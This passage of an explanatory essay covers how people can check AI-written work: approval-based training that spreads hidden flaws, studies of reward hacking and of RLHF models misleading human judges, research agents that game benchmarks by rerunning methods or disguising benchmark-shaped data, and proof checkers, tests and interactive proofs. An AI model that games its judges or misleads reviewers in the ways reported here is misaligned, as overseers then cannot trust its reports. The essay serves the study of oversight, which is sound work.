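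A plan for opening a second shop also has parts that the owner can check easily. She can add up the budget, compare the rents with local advertisements and confirm that the hours suit her staff. If a critic points out that the lease forbids hairdressing, she can read the clause. She may check these parts better than the AI, because she knows the town.

She can't tell from any of that whether the plan is good. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) puts product strategy in the hardest group of tasks, which are both new and hard to check automatically, so people have to specify and verify the work themselves. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the cost of human checking as the checker's wage multiplied by the time it takes to get feedback, divided by the checker's expertise. She would find out in a day that a booking system double-books customers, but feedback on a second shop may take two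 years, and she has to open the shop to get it.

Christiano's point about confirming flaws is also weaker here. A critic may be right that a rival will respond by cutting prices, but no one can demonstrate this the way Alice can demonstrate an attack. The AI also cannot attach a proof that the plan will succeed. Even if the shop closes after two years, the owner may not know whether the plan was bad or good but unlucky.

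## What training on human approval does when the judges miss errors

Suppose the company behind the shop owner's coding tool trains its next version to write programs like the ones she and thousands of other customers accepted, and throws away the ones they sent back. If a customer accepts a program without noticing a flaw, the flaw at first affects only her shop, but training on her approval teaches the tool to produce it for everyone.

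Suppose half of the tool's programs are good, 30% have visible flaws such as double bookings, and 20% have hidden flaws such as unprotected card numbers. A hidden flaw is one that customers will usually miss with the evidence and time they have. Customers approve 90% of the good programs, 10% of the visibly flawed ones, and 90% of those with hidden flaws, which look the same to them as good ones. Altogether they approve 66% of the programs (45% + 3% + 18%).

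If each new version produces the same mix of programs that customers approved in the previous round, the new share of any kind of program is

new share = old share × approval rate for that kind / approval rate for all programs.

Good programs therefore rise from 50% to 45/66, or about 68%, after one round.

| Rounds of training | Good | Visible flaws | Hidden flaws | Approved | False acceptance rate |
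|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 66.0% | 42.0% |
| 1 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 27.3% | 86.4% | 78.6% |
| 2 | 71.1% | 0.5% | 28.4% | 89.6% | 88.5% |
| 3 | 71.4% | 0.1% | 28.6% | 90.0% | 89.8% |

Training removes almost all the visible flaws. But customers approve good programs and programs with hidden flaws at the same rate, so the ratio between the two stays at 5 to 2. Good programs never exceed 5/7 of the total, about 71%, however long the company trains.

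Customers are better off, since the share of programs that fail has fallen from 50% to about 29%. But hidden flaws are more common, and customers miss nearly all the remaining failures. Their false acceptance rate has more than doubled because the failures they used to catch are gone. They now approve failed programs as often as good ones, so approval is no longer evidence that a program works. Meanwhile, the company sees its approval rate rise from 66% to 90%.

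Real training is less crude than this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers gradually adjust the system towards outputs that score highly with a reward model trained on people's ratings. This still pushes the system in the same direction, and the reward model may add mistakes of its own.

### If hidden flaws cost less

A tool that skips the work of protecting card numbers has more time for features that customers can see. Suppose it can write eleven programs with hidden flaws in the time it takes to write ten good ones, and the company trains it on every program customers approve. The ratio of programs with hidden flaws to good ones then grows by 10% each round. After ten rounds, programs with hidden flaws outnumber good ones. After thirty, only about one program in eight is good, but customers still approve 90% of the tool's programs.

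It could also go the other way. If a convincing fake takes more effort than good work, the same arithmetic favours good work.

It would also help a great deal if customers were slightly better at catching hidden flaws. If they approved 81% of the programs with hidden flaws instead of 90%, more than 95% of the programs would be good after twenty rounds. But that assumes they are equally likely to catch every hidden flaw. If they aren't, how good the programs can get depends on the flaws they are worst at catching. Suppose they approve 72% of programs with one kind of hidden flaw and 90% of programs with another, equally common kind. The average is still 81%, but the second kind never disappears, and the share of good programs levels off at 5/6, about 83%.

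### Random mistakes and mistakes a system can learn to cause

Customers who made their mistakes at random would do much less damage. If they approved 90% of good programs and 42% of failures, whatever the flaw, their approval rate and false acceptance rate would start out the same as in the first example. But the odds that a program is good would slightly more than double each round. Good programs would make up 68% of the total after one round, 82% after two and 91% after three, and the share would keep rising towards 100%.

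Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived this result for a simplified model of a common training method, in which an AI answers the same question several times and learns from the answers that score above the group's average. They compare the process to natural selection. If *p* is the share of bad answers, it changes over time as

d*p*/d*t* = −η (*J*/σ) *p*²(1 − *p*)²,

where η is the learning rate, σ measures how much the scores vary, and *J* is the share of good answers the judge approves minus the share of bad ones. Everything except *J* is positive, so *J* alone decides the direction. If *J* is above zero, bad answers die out, and a noisier judge only makes this slower. If it is zero, training achieves nothing, and if it is negative, bad answers take over. In the booking example, *J* starts at a respectable 0.48 and falls to zero as the visible flaws disappear.

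Experiments that deliberately add random mistakes mostly have similar results. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), an AI learned to write code from a checker that sometimes gave the wrong verdict. The AI's best test score was 0.892 when the checker wrongly approved 5% of bad programs and rejected 5% of good ones. When both error rates were 30%, its best score was still 0.869.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested what happens when the checker's mistakes follow a pattern. They trained small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and deliberately gave the checker a weakness. In one version, it approved any answer containing the word "Certainly". The models learned to begin with that word and still did most of the arithmetic correctly, but they stopped improving too early. In another version, the checker approved any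 answer containing "python". The models learned to write what looked like computer code and then make up the result.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports final accuracy in these experiments of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for an accurate checker.

The checker's error rate at the start of training did not reliably predict how much it would harm the models. Egashira and colleagues also tested checkers that approved wrong answers close to the right one. Checkers that approved only answers that were too high, or only those that were too low, made fewer mistakes at first than one that approved both, but the models ended up worse. When the models had only stopped improving, using an accurate checker at one step in ten was mostly enough. Preventing the collapse with "python" required an accurate checker at every second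 step.

A system can find weaknesses in its judge that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe an AI judge that tended to approve any answer with a thoughtful-sounding opening. After another model was trained against this judge, 94% of its outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". But they also found cases in which false approvals did not spread. In one, the tests for a set of programming problems passed some incorrect programs, which inflated the training score, but the share of false approvals didn't grow over 800 training steps and accuracy on new problems was unaffected. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends mainly on whether the system can find a mistake in the judge and reproduce it.

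*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) followed this process in open-ended medical and science questions. A fairly weak AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, marked each answer against a list of criteria, and the model in training learned from the marks. Three much stronger models marked the same answers, but their marks were not used in training. Of the criteria that the weak judge newly marked as met, the share that all three stronger models marked as unmet rose from 39% to 65% during training for medicine, and from 63% to 75% for science.

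The weak judge often accepted work that met only one of a criterion's two requirements. With a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. The stronger judge made the same kinds of mistakes, but only about a seventh as many.

### An experiment with human judges

The judges in those experiments were programs and AI models. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024, published at ICLR 2025), Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured how training a model on human approval affects people's ability to spot its errors.

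The researchers used two tasks. In the first, a language model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The 35 people hired as judges, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They had the passage in front of them, but it was about 5,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), which is a lot to read in that time. In the second task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run it and write their own tests. In both tasks, the judges earned more money for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from before or after the training.

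For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one based on people's verdicts on similar arguments and one based on users' votes in Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two AI answers. For programming, a pilot study had shown that people mostly tried a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available for the problem.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | False acceptance rate before | After |
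|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The false acceptance rate rose by 24.1 points in the first reading experiment and by 18.3 points in the programming one, while correctness barely improved in any of the three experiments. To keep the comparison fair, Wen and colleagues calculated these rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

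The students judging the programs tried at least as hard after the model's training, spending slightly longer on each program (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether the work was correct. Those models improved at the tasks, and people were much less likely to accept their mistakes.

After training on the flawed rewards, the reading model argued for wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and fewer self-contradictions. The programs became harder to read, and incorrect ones could pass all three to five tests a student wrote, whereas before training they had typically failed the first. A shop owner who tries a few bookings tests her program in much the same way.

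### What was wrong with the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had planned to build on this work, but they found serious problems when they looked at its code. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they argue that much of the effect may come from an unrealistic training setup.

During training on the reading task, the reward model received only the question, the two possible answers and the argument. Without the story, it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The model being trained saw only the beginning of the story. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories contained enough information to settle the question, and it answered no for about 88% of them. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly. When the researchers repeated the original training, the model ended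 up choosing the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then reran the Chatbot Arena version with the full story available to both models. They also switched to a newer language model that could handle longer texts, and asked it to reason before answering. During training, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% along with the reward, whereas in the original setup accuracy had slipped as the reward rose.

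It isn't clear which change made the difference, because Chandna and colleagues did not have the computing budget to test each one separately. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model and the new prompts, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. They take this as a sign that the original result was fragile.

They also ran no experiment with people. The corrected model still got more than a quarter of the questions wrong, and nobody has measured whether people find those wrong answers more convincing than the ones it gave before training. They also did not rerun the other reading experiment, which used a reward model with the same blind spot.

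They also did not repeat the programming experiment. They found that the setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. But they wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

Their article includes a reply from the original authors, who say the flaws in the reward models were deliberate. They wanted to imitate poor supervision, and a real person with limited time can't check a long article for every answer either. They add that popular training software commonly cuts off long texts, and that companies with less computing power than the leading labs may still do this. They say they never instructed the model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so. They consider fooling the human judges an unintended result because the reward models' weaknesses differed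 enough from the judges' own.

Chandna and colleagues answer that the paper never mentioned these choices, even though the choices probably made the effect larger. The reading task drew on earlier research in which judges who could not see the story had other help, such as a tool that checked quotations.

The reply is correct that some judges are in the reward model's position. The shop owner can't check password storage, just as the reward model couldn't check a story it had never seen. But the reading model couldn't do its task either, so it could raise its score only by arguing better, whereas a current coding tool can often write secure code if someone asks for it. The reading results show that training against a judge who can't check the work can make wrong answers more convincing to people. They don't measure how much ordinary training does this, and the 24-point increase is a poor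 estimate of it.

The programming result holds up better because its reward resembled the way people actually tested the programs, but it is based on ten students and one small model.

The critics don't dispute the general mechanism. Chandna and colleagues call it clearly true that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. It also increased all four kinds of misleading language that the researchers measured in a simulated marketplace. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains that if raters prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and training on those scores makes the AI agree even with false claims.

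### Tasks on which nobody is a good judge

A security engineer could check the shop owner's program, so the company could replace its customers' approvals with an engineer's. For some tasks there is no such expert. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) discuss "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. A task is fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success, and hard to supervise if people systematically misjudge the results. Recognising a picture of a bus is fuzzy but easy to supervise, because people are very good at it even though it is hard to write down what makes a picture a picture of a bus.

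This paper, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, is mainly concerned with a plan to have AI agents do the research that is supposed to make later AI systems safe. Someone eventually has to combine this research into an estimate of how likely the next system is to be secretly pursuing its own goals. Nobody can test that directly by giving a system the chance to cause a disaster, so researchers have to rely on indirect signs, such as its answers to questions designed to catch it lying, and judge how strong that evidence is.

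Bowkis and colleagues argue that the research could look convincing and be badly wrong even if no AI is trying to sabotage it. Developers train the agents on human approval, which removes the mistakes that reviewers notice. The mistakes that remain are concentrated where reviewers are least likely to find them, as in the booking example.

They expect other differences from human research to make this worse. An AI may make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, it might save a test of whether a model is scheming as "scheming_test.py", and the model being tested can see from the name what the test is for. An AI may also rely on arguments that people can't follow, or produce so much work that reviewers start to rush.

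People can also draw the wrong conclusion from correct papers by treating them as independent evidence. Suppose ten papers each give good reason to halve the odds that the next system is dangerous. If the papers are independent, together they cut the odds about a thousandfold. If all ten depend on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and that theory is wrong, they may give almost no reason to lower the odds. AI agents with the same training are especially likely to share assumptions.

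Human scientists have made large collective mistakes as well. In the nineteenth century most physicists believed that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether, and they gave up this belief only after experiments and a better theory. Bowkis and colleagues accept that repeated testing corrects many errors in science, but they worry that a wrong safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

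This is an argument about future research, and they have no experiment showing that errors gather this way. The results with weak AI judges make it plausible, but Mahmoud and colleagues saw no such growth with a stronger judge. How far the argument applies probably depends on how much safety research is hard to supervise. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) is more hopeful. Much of this research is experimental and looks to him like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. He expects more trouble with conceptual work, where the main way to evaluate an idea is to think about it.

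Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying the problem using tasks that are easy for an expert to judge but hard for everyone else. The expert's verdict would show whether a method helps non-experts judge better. A shop owner with an AI-written payment system would make a good test subject.

### When a benchmark decides

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which Anthropic published in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used test scores instead of a fallible reviewer to judge AI agents' work. They had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten known faults in small language models, including deception, flattery and inventing facts. The agents read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one graphics processor, saw the score and tried again, for up to two days. Several benchmarks measured each fault. Chen and colleagues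 kept one further benchmark hidden from the agents and rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

For all ten faults, the agents' top-ranked method also improved the score on the hidden benchmark. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on larger models. For seven of the faults, Chen and colleagues had also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea every time. They acknowledge that this comparison favors the agents, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* reports an earlier experiment, also with a measurable goal, in which AI agents scored 0.97 and two human researchers scored 0.23.

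Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis and colleagues' warning and agree that their results may not carry over to hard-to-supervise research. The two papers are about different kinds of work. People still had to decide which faults to measure, and they had to inspect each benchmark before the agents started. The agents could do nothing about a fault that had no benchmark.

Benchmarks also act as judges, and a system can learn their weaknesses. When the agents in one test had only one benchmark to improve, their methods did not work more generally, so the main experiment used three to five benchmarks for each fault. Some of these used an AI to grade answers, which made them less objective than an arithmetic problem with one right answer.

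The agents sometimes cheated, and a monitoring system flagged 39 of their 1,601 methods (2.4%). In most of these cases, the agent had rerun the same method hoping for a lucky score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Others disguised training data that copied the format of a benchmark. None of the flagged methods became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues note that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

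The check on general abilities could also miss large drops. One of its three tests used 200 questions to measure how well a model follows instructions, which was only enough to reliably detect a drop of more than about 11 to 13 percentage points. The winning method's score on this test fell in all ten cases, including five drops of between 9.5 and 12 points, but all of those methods passed the check.

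## Checks that need little expertise: proof checkers, tests and random samples

The customers, students and AI judges whose approval shaped those systems all had to form an opinion of the work. Sometimes a person can avoid this by using a check that gives the right result even if they don't understand the work. For example, a cashier who knows nothing about printing can check a banknote by holding it under an ultraviolet lamp. Mathematicians already have such a check for proofs, and the shop owner would like one for code.

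### What a proof checker checks

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked at the level of the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A formal proof includes every step, even those that an ordinary proof leaves for a trained reader to fill in. This usually makes it far too long for a person to check, so a computer checks it.

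Lean is the most popular language for writing such proofs. Its core program, the kernel, checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions or earlier steps by one of a few fixed rules. If any step doesn't, the kernel rejects the proof, no matter who wrote it or how persuasive it sounds.

In 2026, AI systems wrote Lean proofs on a scale that people had expected to take years. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, but two months into the checking a reviewer's question exposed a gap that took him a year to repair. Anthropic had dozens of Claude agents translate a simplified version of his argument into Lean. In 11 days they wrote 13 million lines of code and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems, and the result passed Lean's check. The researcher in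 charge gave only occasional instructions about what to prove next.

The classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry, originally took about 100 mathematicians roughly 15,000 pages to prove. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how company staff directed AI agents to formalise it in the proof checker Lean, which took 24 days and 43.1 million lines. Most of the errors they found in the published arguments were minor, but 34 departures from the published record were noteworthy. The most serious concerned a key step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook's *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) notes that the theorem is true but its published proof was wrong. Expert referees had missed the flaw, which the work in Lean revealed.

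A proof checker can itself have faults. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows the proof checker Lean accepting a very short, meaningless proof of Fermat's theorem. The security firm had found that when Lean was asked for one character from an extremely distant position in a text, its logical definition gave an empty text, but its compiled code gave the whole text. These answers contradict each other, and a contradiction can be used to prove any statement, including Fermat's theorem.

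The trick relies on trusting the compiled code, not on a fault in the kernel, and Lean lists that trust as an extra axiom when a user asks what the proof assumes. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. The hypothesis is a famous conjecture connected with the distribution of prime numbers. Andrew Sutherland of MIT checked the proof with an affected version of Lean. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof's main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out this trick. Two kernels written independently by other people also accepted the whole proof.

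Running these checks takes some computer skill but no knowledge of number theory. They also work when the AI is deceptive, because a more convincing argument doesn't make the kernel any more likely to accept a false proof.

### Whether the formal statement is the intended one

Lean confirms that a proof establishes its formal statement. People still have to decide whether that statement means what they had in mind.

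The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four conditions for trusting a Lean proof. The formal statement must be right, the code must compile, it must prove exactly that statement, and the proof must be valid. Software could test the last three. The communities relied for the first on experts who had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems. Anthropic likewise used a program to confirm that Claude had proved Mathlib's version of Fermat's theorem.

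A formal statement can look right but mean something else. In Lean, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, because natural numbers can't be negative. Someone who reads a theorem about subtraction without knowing this may misunderstand it.

The statement of Fermat's theorem is short enough that a reader who remembers powers from school can nearly check it herself. The classification is much harder to state because it includes 26 exceptional groups that fit no general pattern. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) defines these groups in Lean and then states the classification without proving it. It also adds an axiom that allows proofs to be left out. That was reasonable for its purpose, but the axiom would make Lean accept any statement, even a false one, which is another reason to look at what a proof assumes.

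Sometimes the formal statement isn't meant to be the paper's main result. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, many of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a Lean blog, warns readers to run some tests before relying on such AI-written code. In a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), the post reports that for about 38 of 290 results, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture from 1960 in full generality, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the full result, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that it did.

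The same gap appears when people use proofs to check software. Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts a list and a proof that the output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, because an empty list is never out of order. The statement to be proved must also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

For the shop owner, a formal statement might be that no one without a valid password ever receives a customer's details. This doesn't cover backups, or staff who should see the calendar but not the phone numbers, even though it sounds complete to her. With a proof checker, she wouldn't have to judge the code, but she would still have to judge the statement, and she might be no better at that.

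Security engineers could write and vet a formal statement of what a booking system must do, as experts did with the statements in Mathlib. Thousands of shops could then demand programs with a proof that they satisfy it. This would work best for requirements that most businesses share. A psychotherapist whose clients' names are themselves confidential would benefit less, unless she knew to ask for a stricter version.

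### Correct proofs that few people understand

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about arithmetic that had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table, or matrix. For a table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. The formulas for larger tables have more terms. The proofs show that the permanent has no shortcut like the one for the determinant, which keeps the number of additions and multiplications manageable as the table grows.

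Both proofs came with Lean versions. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who has written a survey of the related P versus NP problem, says these certify correctness well beyond what a journal would normally demand. But he introduces his discussion of the methods with "From what little I understand so far". According to *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic's paper runs to 70 pages, with roughly 73,000 lines of Lean, and no mathematician had checked it when it was released.

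Until recently, mathematicians usually learned that a theorem was true by following its proof or trusting someone who had. Now they can know that one is true before anyone can explain why. The Riemann proof is an extreme case. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Alpöge released it only as code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

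The checker is enough for a cryptographer who only wants to know whether a conjecture is true. But if she wants to use the idea elsewhere, she needs to know why it is true, and 17 million lines of accepted code don't show her that. Anthropic says formal proofs may be the only feasible way for mathematicians to keep up with AI, but it does not think they should replace readable ones.

The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, have made authors' understanding a separate requirement. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says AI has made it much easier to write a paper that solves an important open problem without understanding the problem, its field or the reasons for studying it. For the 2027 conference, each submission needs a video of an author explaining the work. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, authors may use AI to prepare their slides, but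 an author must give the talk, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. This check needs expert judges, because no program can check explanations the way Lean checks proofs.

People can also check AI's work first and come to understand it later. Aaronson mentions a new algorithm for finding the cheapest network that connects a set of points. Its three human authors credit the main ideas entirely to AI. They verified the work carefully, then simplified and clarified it. They were experts, though, and the shop owner could not do the same with her program.

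### What running a program shows

Most software comes without a proof, so people test it by running it. Suppose the shop owner and her friends make 300 bookings of the kinds her customers usually make, and all of them work. If 1% of such bookings failed, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So she can be fairly confident, without reading the code, that fewer than 1% of ordinary bookings fail.

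This reasoning holds only if the test bookings resemble real ones. It doesn't cover a thief, whose requests won't be a random sample of what ordinary customers ask for.

Tests can rarely cover every possible input. A small function that takes two 32-bit numbers, a common size, has about 18 quintillion possible inputs. Trying them all at a billion tests a second would take around 585 years. A proof can cover them all at once because its steps hold for any two numbers.

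Long use without a noticeable theft is also weaker evidence of security than it seems. Suppose half of all such programs are insecure, and an insecure one has a 10% chance of suffering a noticeable theft in a year. After a year without one, the probability that the program is insecure has dropped only from 50% to about 47%.

But some very quick tests would catch serious flaws. Deng and colleagues found an application that let visitors in without checking their passwords. Its owner could have discovered the problem in ten seconds by typing a wrong password. She would have needed no expertise, but she would have had to think of the test. Experts can do this for her by writing a list of things to try, or a program that attacks the system automatically, as Wu and colleagues did for their benchmark. She then only has to read whether the application passed.

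How much a passing result shows depends on which tests were run. If the AI that wrote the program also writes the tests, a requirement it overlooked will probably be missing from both. And if developers reward an AI for passing a fixed set of tests, it may learn to pass them without becoming more reliable, as happened in the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues.

### Putting questions to a stronger party

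The AI may know what is on a fixed list of tests. A person can avoid this problem by choosing questions at random.

A colour-blind man has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him. His friend says they are different colours. He hides them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then brings them out and asks her whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and the chance of ten correct guesses in a row would be 1 in 1,024. After ten right answers, he has excellent evidence of a difference he can't see.

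Computer scientists call this kind of exchange an interactive proof. A powerful prover makes a claim, and a much weaker verifier asks questions that a prover with a false claim will probably fail. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) adapted the idea to a person questioning a language model in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. Their verifier decides in advance the highest acceptable chance of accepting a false claim (δ) and of failing to accept a true one (γ).

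The person begins with an evidence score of 1. Before each check, she needs an upper limit on the chance that a false claim would pass it, which Zhang and colleagues write as q̄. If the claim passes, she multiplies her score by 1/q̄. If it fails, she rejects the claim. She accepts the claim once her score reaches 1/δ and rejects it if she runs out of time first. With δ at 5%, she needs a score of 20. If a false claim would pass each check at most half the time, her score doubles with each pass, going 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, and she accepts after the fifth.

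The threshold works because a false claim can't raise the score on average. It doubles the score at most half the time and otherwise reduces it to zero. A score that starts at 1 and never grows on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20. This holds however cleverly the AI answers, even if it adapts to her earlier questions.

People also make slips. If *q* is the limit for a check that she carries out correctly, and she does so with probability at least *c*, then

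q̄ = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

When *q* is one half and she gets 99% of checks right, five passes are still enough, and a true claim survives them at least 95% of the time, provided the AI always answers properly. If she gets only 90% right, she needs six passes, and a true claim is sure to survive only at least about 53% of the time. Each added check makes a false claim less likely to get through, but also gives her another chance to reject a true claim by mistake.

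All this assumes that someone knows *q* and *c*. For some tasks, *q* follows from mathematics. Nobody has measured *c*, and Zhang and colleagues ran no experiment with people.

Zhang and colleagues reported simulations in which one AI model questioned another without prescribed checks. On difficult science questions, a small Claude model accepted 67% of a larger one's correct first answers and 15% of its wrong ones. On a harder exam, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones. They suggest that the smaller model may have lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims and challenged only those it partly understood.

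### One mistake in a schedule and one in a matrix

Zhang and colleagues' main example is a conference schedule that an AI says has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, for example that a speaker's two sessions must not overlap. She then draws requirements at random and checks each one by comparing the times, which anyone who can read a clock can do.

The number of checks she needs depends on how many requirements the schedule breaks. Suppose there are 200 requirements and the schedule breaks 10. Each random check has a 5% chance of finding a conflict, so the chance that *n* checks all miss is 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 5% at the 59th check. If the schedule breaks only one requirement, that chance is 0.995ⁿ, and she needs 598 checks. The table also shows what happens if she never checks the same requirement twice.

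| Broken requirements out of 200 | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one, with repeats | Without repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11 | 11 |
| 10 | 59 | 51 |
| 1 | 598 | 190 |

A random sample can show the organiser, with little effort, that a schedule is mostly right. Sampling saves her almost no effort if she needs the schedule to be completely right, because finding a single conflict is quicker by checking all 200 requirements, which also makes her certain.

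Zhang and colleagues' guarantee has to cover the worst case, a schedule with only one conflict, so each pass adds very little evidence. With 100 requirements and a person who carries out 90% of checks correctly, acceptance takes 332 passes. If she uses only one question in five for random draws and the rest to follow up on whatever looks suspicious, it takes 1,663, because the follow-up questions carry no guarantee. With a 10% error rate, she would almost certainly make a mistake along the way.

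A test that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977 can find a single mistake much faster. Suppose an AI multiplies two matrices, *A* and *B*, and says the product is *C*. To check this, a person picks a random column *r* of zeros and ones, multiplies *B* by *r*, multiplies the result by *A*, and compares that with *C* times *r*. If *C* is the true product, the two always match.

Suppose the AI multiplies the matrix *A*, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), by the matrix *B*, with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the AI gives 51 for the last entry.

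| Random column *r* | *A* times (*B* times *r*) | *C* times *r* | Mistake found |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | no |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | no |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | yes |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | yes |

Two of the four possible columns reveal the mistake, and at least half do for matrices of any size. The columns can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only in the position that multiplies a wrong entry, and the two sides can't match for both columns in a pair. One round therefore misses an error at most half the time, and five independent rounds miss it at most 1 time in 32.

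The saving grows with the size of the matrices. For two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, five rounds take about one sixty-seventh as many additions and multiplications as computing the product by the schoolbook method. For very large matrices, checking the product is provably faster than computing it by even the best possible method. Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that OpenAI proved in November 2026 that multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes roughly *n*²·²⁵ operations. Each round of Freivalds' test takes roughly *n*².

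### What spreads an error out

The wrong entry is in one place in the matrix, just as a conflict is in one place in the schedule. If the person recomputed random entries of a 1,000-by-1,000 product, each try would have a one-in-a-million chance of finding the error. Freivalds' test does better because every question combines many entries, so one wrong number changes the answers to at least half of all possible questions.

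A small check can catch an error anywhere in a piece of work only if the parts fit together by exact rules. For example, a card company calculates the last digit of a card number from the other digits, so if any one of them is wrong, the last digit won't match. In the early 1990s, computer scientists proved that anyone can rewrite a formal proof in a longer form that makes errors easier to find. If the claim is false, the longer form has errors almost everywhere, so a checker who reads a few random symbols will probably find one.

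A business strategy has no such rules. The plan for the shop owner's second salon might contain 200 correct figures and one false assumption, that customers will cross the river to reach it. Checking the rents, wages and opening hours at random won't reveal the problem, because they would be the same whether or not the assumption was true. She also has no complete list of requirements to sample from. If she asks the AI to write one, it may leave out the same consideration it left out of the plan.

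Legal opinions are similar, although random checks work very well on parts of them. AI systems sometimes invent court cases. If a third of the citations in an opinion are invented, looking up eight at random will catch at least one about 96% of the time. A client can do this with a public database and no legal training. But an opinion may cite forty real cases and describe each accurately, yet omit the recent judgment that overruled the most important one, and checking a sample of the forty will not reveal the omission.

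Even with a complete list, the shop owner would find some checks hard to carry out. Comparing two times in a schedule takes no special skill, but deciding whether an old case about a bakery applies to a hair salon takes a lawyer, and two good lawyers may disagree. Zhang and colleagues exclude such contested judgements from their guarantees. They also exclude questions about how a program behaves on every input, such as whether a stranger could ever read the shop owner's customer list.

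## Using AI critics and debates to help a weaker judge

Anyone who knows the traffic on the bridge could tell the shop owner that customers won't cross the river to a second salon, and she would understand the problem immediately. A second AI might be able to point out such problems to her.
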